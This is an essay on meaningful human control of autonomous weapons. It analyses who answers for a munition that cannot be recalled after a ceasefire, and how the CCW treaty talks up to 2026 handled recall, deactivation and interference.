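The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of meaningful human control in 2018. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises it, a system must track the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to a human who understood what it could do. Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) traces the test to work on free will, in which a person has "guidance control" over an action if she can reason about it, respond to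 ethical considerations and make the decision with her own faculties.

Neither condition requires a radio link, so a weapon without a receiver could pass the test. A drone with a perfect link could still fail it if its operator were untrained.

A fixed mission order does well on tracing, because the weapon's effects can be traced to the commander who gave the order, provided that he understood the weapon. It does worse on tracking, because the weapon keeps acting on the reasons the commander had at launch, even if they no longer apply an hour later. A timer or an instruction to abort if people are nearby would let the weapon respond to a few more reasons, but only ones that somebody had thought of.

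Devitt compares a weapon to an arrow. If an expert archer waits for a lull in the wind before shooting and something unforeseen happens while the arrow is in the air, people have mostly regarded the result as terrible but not immoral. She then considers a projectile that could turn aside if a child walked into the target building, and suggests that preventing the harm would be just. The archer's excuse depends on his having had no better arrow, so an army that could have bought a munition with an abort function has a weaker excuse.

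With a fixed rule of conduct, the difficulties are almost reversed. A weapon that never attacks a marked hospital tracks one important reason very reliably, even when the commander's own reasons are bad. It fails in the case of the false hospital, where the usual reason no longer applies. Tracing is also harder. If the rule stops the drone from striking and the guns there go on shelling the town, no one person will have had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the deaths. The engineer who wrote the rule understood the weapon but knew nothing about this building, and the commander knew about the building but could not change the rule.

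Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can give a moral explanation, nobody who can account for the decision in public, or nobody who can prevent the harm. Holding the launching officer responsible can provide somebody to blame, and good records help with explanations. But while a weapon without a receiver is in flight, generally nobody on its owner's side can prevent the harm, even if it is clear afterwards whom to punish.

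### A strike after the ceasefire

Suppose a brigade launches a radar-hunting munition at 10:00, with enough fuel for six hours. The brigade knows that peace talks are under way. At 11:00 the two governments announce a binding ceasefire that begins at noon. At 13:00 the munition finds an enemy radar and dives on it, killing two of the crew and a farmer.

Three systems could deal with these deaths. One is the criminal courts, which would look for a person with a guilty mind and might well find none. Breaking a ceasefire is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, and soldiers operating a radar do not become protected persons just because a ceasefire has begun. The farmer's death would be a war crime only if someone had deliberately attacked him or had expected clearly excessive harm to civilians.

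State responsibility is broader. The main rules are the UN International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A strike at 13:00 would therefore normally breach the ceasefire whether or not anyone in the brigade was to blame. Malik and colleagues add that nobody needs to prove the state controlled the machine at the time, because that kind of test applies to groups outside the state's own forces.

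An army can demote or dismiss someone for negligence that is not a war crime. After a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined sixteen people but charged none of them with a crime, because its investigators concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital. The gunship had a human crew who could have stopped firing. So Human Rights Watch is right that criminal law often fails after a mistaken attack, but it can also fail when people control the weapon.

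The table compares the same strike under four designs. In the last design, the munition has a command link and a fixed rule against attacking during a declared ceasefire. Headquarters signals the munition when a ceasefire begins, and two officers acting together can override the rule.

| | Full link | Stop-only channel | No receiver | Fixed rule with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator could have done | Recalled or redirected it | Sent the stop order | Nothing after launch | Checked that it had received the ceasefire notice |
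| What the commander could have done | Ordered the recall and checked that it happened | Ordered the stop and checked that someone sent it | Waited for the talks, or set a shorter mission | Refused to approve an override |
| What the designer could have done | Made it confirm each order | Added a timer that stops it without renewals | Added a timer, or kept a stop-only channel | Made it wait for confirmation that fighting continued |
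| What the state could have done | Told every unit at once | Told every unit at once | Warned the enemy to switch off radars in the area | Sent the notice, and restricted who may override |
| Evidence likely to survive | Orders, confirmations and video at the control station | A log of orders sent, perhaps without proof of arrival | Mission file, launch approval and design papers | The notice, the munition's warning and two named approvals |
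| Who should answer first | The operator, or whoever failed to tell him | The same people, or whoever chose the link-loss default | The officer who approved the launch, and whoever chose the design | The officers who overrode the rule, or whoever failed to send the notice |

The case against an individual is clearest when the operator has a full link to the weapon. An operator who heard about the ceasefire at 11:00 and did nothing for two hours could expect severe discipline. If he also watched the farmer on video and let the attack continue, a prosecutor might argue that destroying a radar during a ceasefire brought so little military advantage that the harm was clearly excessive. The duty to cancel an attack would also apply to him, because he could have cancelled it.

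The operator of a weapon with a stop-only channel may say that he sent the stop order but it never arrived. The station's log can support his claim that he sent it. Confirming that it never arrived would require a transmitter on the munition, because the explosion has probably destroyed the munition's own records.

If the munition has no receiver, the operator has a complete defence for everything after 10:00, but his commander does not. The commander launched a six-hour munition while negotiators were meeting, so he could have foreseen this particular ceasefire, not just the general possibility that a war may end. After the announcement, the state could also have told the enemy the search area and when the fuel would run out. The enemy could then have switched off its radars, leaving the radar-hunting munition nothing to attack, which might have saved all three people. Failing to send that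 warning would be a new fault that the missing receiver does not excuse.

The 2001 articles also oblige a state to stop a continuing wrongful act. If forty such munitions were still searching after noon, the state might be unable to comply until they ran out of fuel.

The override leaves the best evidence, as in Arkin's design, but the record does not prove the officers guilty. If the enemy broke the ceasefire first and was using the radar to shoot down aircraft, the record would support the officers' defence.

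### When the state says that it was hacked

The launching state may claim that someone else caused the strike. If an enemy hijacked the munition and steered it into the radar, the attack would not be the state's conduct, although the state might still answer for failing to secure the weapon. If the enemy only jammed the recall order, the strike would still be the state's act, because the munition did what the state had programmed it to do.

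In the jamming case, the state could plead force majeure. The 2001 articles excuse a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made compliance materially impossible. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk. An army would have great difficulty avoiding either exception if it expected jamming and still programmed its munitions to continue without contact, or if it chose to leave out the receiver. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation for material loss.

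The weapon's design partly determines how plausibly a state can claim it was hijacked. The claim is most plausible if the weapon has a full control link. If the weapon accepts only a stop command, a forged order can only end the mission, so the state would have to claim that the intruder had used the receiver to break into the rest of the weapon's systems. A weapon with no receiver cannot take orders in flight, so the state would have to blame tampering before launch or a false navigation signal.

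The state would hold most of the evidence, and as with the drone that Iran captured in 2011, each government would have reasons to prefer its own version of events. Cryptography could help a little. Digital signatures would let outsiders check the orders in the log, but not whether someone had stolen the key used to sign them. The army could also publish a short digital fingerprint of its log every day, which would reveal practically nothing about the contents but would expose any later changes.

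Human Rights Watch says that responsibility would be relatively easy to assign to the state that used the weapon. Getting compensation from that state would be harder. In a later report, Human Rights Watch notes that sovereign immunity protects governments from suits over their use of weapons, especially in combat abroad, so the farmer's family would probably need their own government to take up the claim. If the two governments settled, the family might be compensated without ever learning whether the munition had been hacked or who had decided that nobody should be able to recall it.

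## Recall and interference in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Governments wrote the rules on war crimes, precautions in attack and state responsibility to cover weapons in general. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva, under the CCW, to discuss whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own. The drafts so far, which are not yet binding, suggest that such rules would allow munitions without receivers, provided that the army using them tightly limits their targets, area and flying time.

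### Control or judgment

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy towards fully autonomous weapons. It wanted people to have such control over individual attacks, so it would not be enough for a minister to approve the weapon or a general to approve the campaign. The key elements it set out in a 2016 briefing included predictable technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, timely human action and the potential for someone to intervene in time.

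Recall is therefore only one part of control as Article 36 understood it. A Ukrainian pilot who picks out a tank on video and loses the link eighteen seconds before impact has had most of the control the group asks for. A Harpy crew has had much less, because it never saw the target.

American diplomats have preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. In a working paper of August 2018, they pointed out that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he approves the machine's recommended strikes by reflex. Conversely, an officer may think hard about where and when to launch a Harpy but have no control over it after launch. A weapon that nobody can recall is therefore easier to reconcile with "judgment" than with "control", although, as Danks noted, some people would call a well-informed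 decision before launch meaningful control.

In 2019 the CCW's member states adopted eleven guiding principles without choosing between the two phrases. Under one principle, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. None of the eleven requires anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch.

Another principle, on interference, is that states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists might get hold of the weapons. This principle is weak, since a state can consider a risk and then do nothing about it. It also doesn't favour any particular remedy, so designers could cite it as a reason either to authenticate the command link or to remove it.

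### China's five marks

China made the inability to stop a weapon part of its definition of the problem. In a position paper of April 2018 it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. China (2022), a working paper for the talks, turned much the same list into the marks of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- lethality, meaning enough explosive or other means to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
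- impossibility for termination, meaning that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation"
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

A munition without a receiver exactly fits the description of impossibility for termination. But China proposed the five marks as a package, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it had all five. The table applies this test to two real weapons and to Colijn and Podar's hypothetical unit that ignores its recall order.

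| Mark | Harpy as first built | Anti-personnel mine | Unit told to "defend at all costs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, after launch | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility for termination | Yes | Yes, until someone clears it | Yes, in effect |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for certain radar signals | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Evolution | No | No | Perhaps |
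| Unacceptable? | No | No | Only if it also kills indiscriminately and evolves |

The ban would cover only some of the weapons that kill indiscriminately. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would outlaw little or nothing that is legal today. A manufacturer could also avoid it by freezing the software before delivery, or by adding an off switch that the enemy could easily jam.

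The paper's wording, that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five, is a little ambiguous. If the five are only examples, having one of them might be enough for a weapon to be banned, and the ban could then cover the Harpy. If a weapon must have all five, the phrase leaves room for a sixth condition, which would make the ban even narrower. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which might leave non-lethal weapons unrestricted.

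*China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the threshold in China's definition "extremely high". Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow, and told the paper's interviewers that rapid advances could soon produce weapons with no human involvement. They may prove right about the autonomy criterion, but their argument doesn't explain why a ban on weapons that nobody can stop should cover only those that also kill indiscriminately and evolve.

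The same Chinese paper describes an "acceptable" weapon as one that always stays under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A Harpy without a receiver clearly meets neither this definition nor the paper's definition of an unacceptable weapon, so it falls into a large gap between the two where China proposes no rule. If states made only the "acceptable" definition binding, they would have the strictest recall requirement that any major power has proposed. This would probably be inconvenient for China, which bought Harpies from Israel in the 1990s.

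### What the Red Cross asks for

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use. It also wants people to supervise these remaining weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. A Harpy with no receiver would not meet that last requirement, even over empty sea.

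The ICRC is asking states to add a power to intervene that it does not think existing law demands in every case. At the expert group's session in late summer 2026, the ICRC's delegate said that the obligations of humanitarian law "do not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". In its account, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, which they can do partly by choosing the time and place. The quotation comes from the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

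ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These stay military while the weapon is in flight, unlike a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while. An operator would therefore have fewer reasons to recall a weapon after launch, though a ceasefire or a surrender would still be among them.

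The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a similar effect. A soldier can become protected from attack in a second, by raising his hands or by being too badly wounded to fight, and recall would rarely be quick enough to save him. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not risk attacking such people.

### A declaration that became softer

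In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Under its first version, states were to design military AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This closely follows a requirement in the Pentagon's directive, the hardest one for a munition without a receiver to meet.

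By November 2023, after other governments had joined, the clause was weaker. Under the new wording, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Deactivation, which designers had previously been expected to provide, was now only an example of what they might provide. The owner of a closed munition could argue that its short flying time and narrow set of targets are safeguards too.

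More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, including Israel and Ukraine but not Russia, China or India. It has no legal force.

### The expert group's drafts

Most of the detailed work since 2017 has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Any CCW member can take part. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, but it did not include a power to stop the weapon among these measures.

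In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on it. In a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called it his "best guess" at what delegations might accept. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) found useful elements in the first version but predicted that the CCW's consensus rule would weaken it.

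The draft at first became more specific about recall. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, lists measures states should take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to make sure that people can deactivate the weapons in good time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

Because of the words "and/or", a munition with no receiver satisfies this measure if a timer disarms it after an hour, as the Hague Convention of 1907 requires of drifting mines, even if the army could not stop it to save the family in the farmyard. A munition that accepted stop orders would also qualify, even if it had no timer and continued its attack whenever the enemy jammed it. The drafters treat a stop order and a timer as substitutes, although a timer is little help when circumstances change suddenly and jamming can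 block a stop order.

The December text also asks states to limit the types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, the number of attacks it can make, and the area and duration of its operation. A cap on attacks is useful when nobody can intervene. The armed robot that mistook delivery vans for enemy vehicles could have attacked 36 of them in six hours, but only three if its software had shut it down after three attacks.

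Another measure would prevent the machine from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The robot ambulance that took a longer detour than its commander had allowed might well violate it. But because the measure restrains only the machine, a commander could still give a weapon a mission order that he could not change afterwards. The text neither requires nor forbids prohibitions that a commander cannot remove.

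The December text also doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or jamming, although states named the first two in their 2019 principles. Nor does it address what a weapon should do by default when it loses its command link. The general rules seem to cover known weaknesses indirectly, because an army cannot control the effects of a weapon that an enemy can easily hijack. But they don't help a designer decide how much security is enough, or whether to protect the command link or remove it.

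### Banned, restricted or allowed

The December text says that states "should" take all of these measures. The ban that matters most for recall is a separate rule against using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Whether using a munition without a receiver breaks this rule depends on where the army sends it and for how long. The table gives some likely results.

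| Use | Can the army anticipate and limit the effects? | Does it meet the deactivation measure? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition without a receiver, half an hour over empty sea, warship radars only, disarms itself afterwards | Probably | Yes, through the timer | Allowed |
| The same munition without the timer | Probably | No | Allowed, but against the recommendation |
| Nine hours over farmland, any radar in a wide band, with a timer | Doubtful | Yes, if nine hours counts as timely | Prohibited if the army cannot foresee what it may hit |
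| Nine hours over a busy town, with a timer | Hardly | Yes, on the same condition | Prohibited |

A weapon without recall would therefore be restricted, with only some uses banned. Adding a receiver might make the farmland mission lawful if someone could watch the area and a recall order would reach the weapon.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the December text calls for human control but doesn't make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition. It proposed an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack it. Such a ban might cover the Harpy as first built, but that would depend on whether control before launch counted, which would revive the old dispute over the meaning of "control".

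Homing torpedoes and most fire-and-forget missiles would fall outside these rules. Shortly before the group adopted its report in September 2026, In den Bosch explained how to read the group's description of an autonomous weapon. According to the UN transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers had picked themselves and a class of targets within which the machine chooses. The description covers any weapon that can choose within a class, whatever its designers intended. A Harpy looking for any radar in a certain band would be covered even if it also had a supervised mode, but a missile fired at one chosen tank would not, although its crew cannot recall it either.

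### The argument over intervening throughout

The dispute over recall became open at the session that began on 31 August 2026. Delegates discussed wording under which people would keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". If states had adopted it, a weapon without a receiver for commands would have been very hard to justify.

Singapore objected that this seemed to impose constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason not to require human approval of every shot, but a weaker one for giving up the ability to intervene at all, since a crew beside its launcher can still stop it from firing again, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

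Israel, which makes the Harpy and the Harop, objected more broadly to the established phrase "human judgment and control" because some readers might take it to mean continuing control over a weapon in operation. In its view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. This is almost exactly the theory of control before launch. Israel welcomed the chair's change to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

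Canada took a middle position, in which people might act before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Bangladesh worried that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural", and that wording such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the text as "requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

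Other safeguards were added or removed during the year. An earlier draft called for effects that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December text omitted this, to the dismay of Human Rights Watch, but a version of it had returned by July. The restriction to military objectives appeared in December, and the ICRC found in August that the chair had dropped the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Several delegations also asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of attacks.

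On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report contained a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to put this into practice. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". An army could use this wording to defend a weapon that cannot be recalled, by arguing that a search area and a timer are indirect control.

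Supporters of stricter rules were less pleased. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, which in the December text had included deactivation. France's list of missing elements included limits on a machine changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters on the day of adoption, so the group may have cut it in the final hours.

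### Who opposes a binding rule

Russia objects more to new law than to the ability to stop a weapon. In a 2022 working paper it accepted that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change how an autonomous weapon operates, or deactivate it. Including a higher-level system would let one machine stop another. At the September meeting Russia again called human control important, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. On this view, Russia could decide for itself whether to have a munition that cannot be recalled, as long as the weapon complied with existing law.

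India called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation", but warned against stigmatising new technology. It wanted the group to keep deliberating and states to compare how they apply the elements at home. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more sessions and specialised subgroups.

Ukraine has a more immediate interest than most states, because it relies on drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, counts Ukraine among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons. That position is compatible with its use of such drones, because on the chair's reading the rules would probably not cover a drone, or its link-loss default, when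 a Ukrainian pilot has chosen the tank it attacks.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and treaty supporters have used it to show how many governments agree with them. In 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. It mainly asked the secretary-general for a report. Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a second resolution, which set up informal consultations. Human Rights Watch reported that this resolution did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously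 opposed them.

The ICRC described the committee's resolution of October 2026 as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Support in the committee had stayed almost level for three years, while the committee went from requesting a report to calling for negotiations. But the resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate, and it doesn't settle whether the eventual rules would require recall.

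The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its allies asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

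The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will then recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol is one option. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding measure and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Russia had promised in September to work constructively, but LB.ua reports that it dragged out the talks.

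Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the group now has a mandate to produce an instrument rather than only collect elements for one, but the states that could block a stricter text in September can still do so in 2028.

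Supporters of a recall requirement could take it to another forum, though South Africa, India and South Korea all warned in September against splitting the talks. Splitting them has a real drawback, because another forum may adopt measures that major military powers oppose. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, but the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine votes against.

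Landmines offer a more hopeful but mixed precedent. The CCW's 1996 protocol let armies keep anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves, and within two years dissatisfied governments had negotiated and signed the Ottawa ban outside the CCW. Most countries have joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never have. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could require a working stop order on every munition. It would bind only the states that joined, which would probably include few of those that build weapons like the Harpy.
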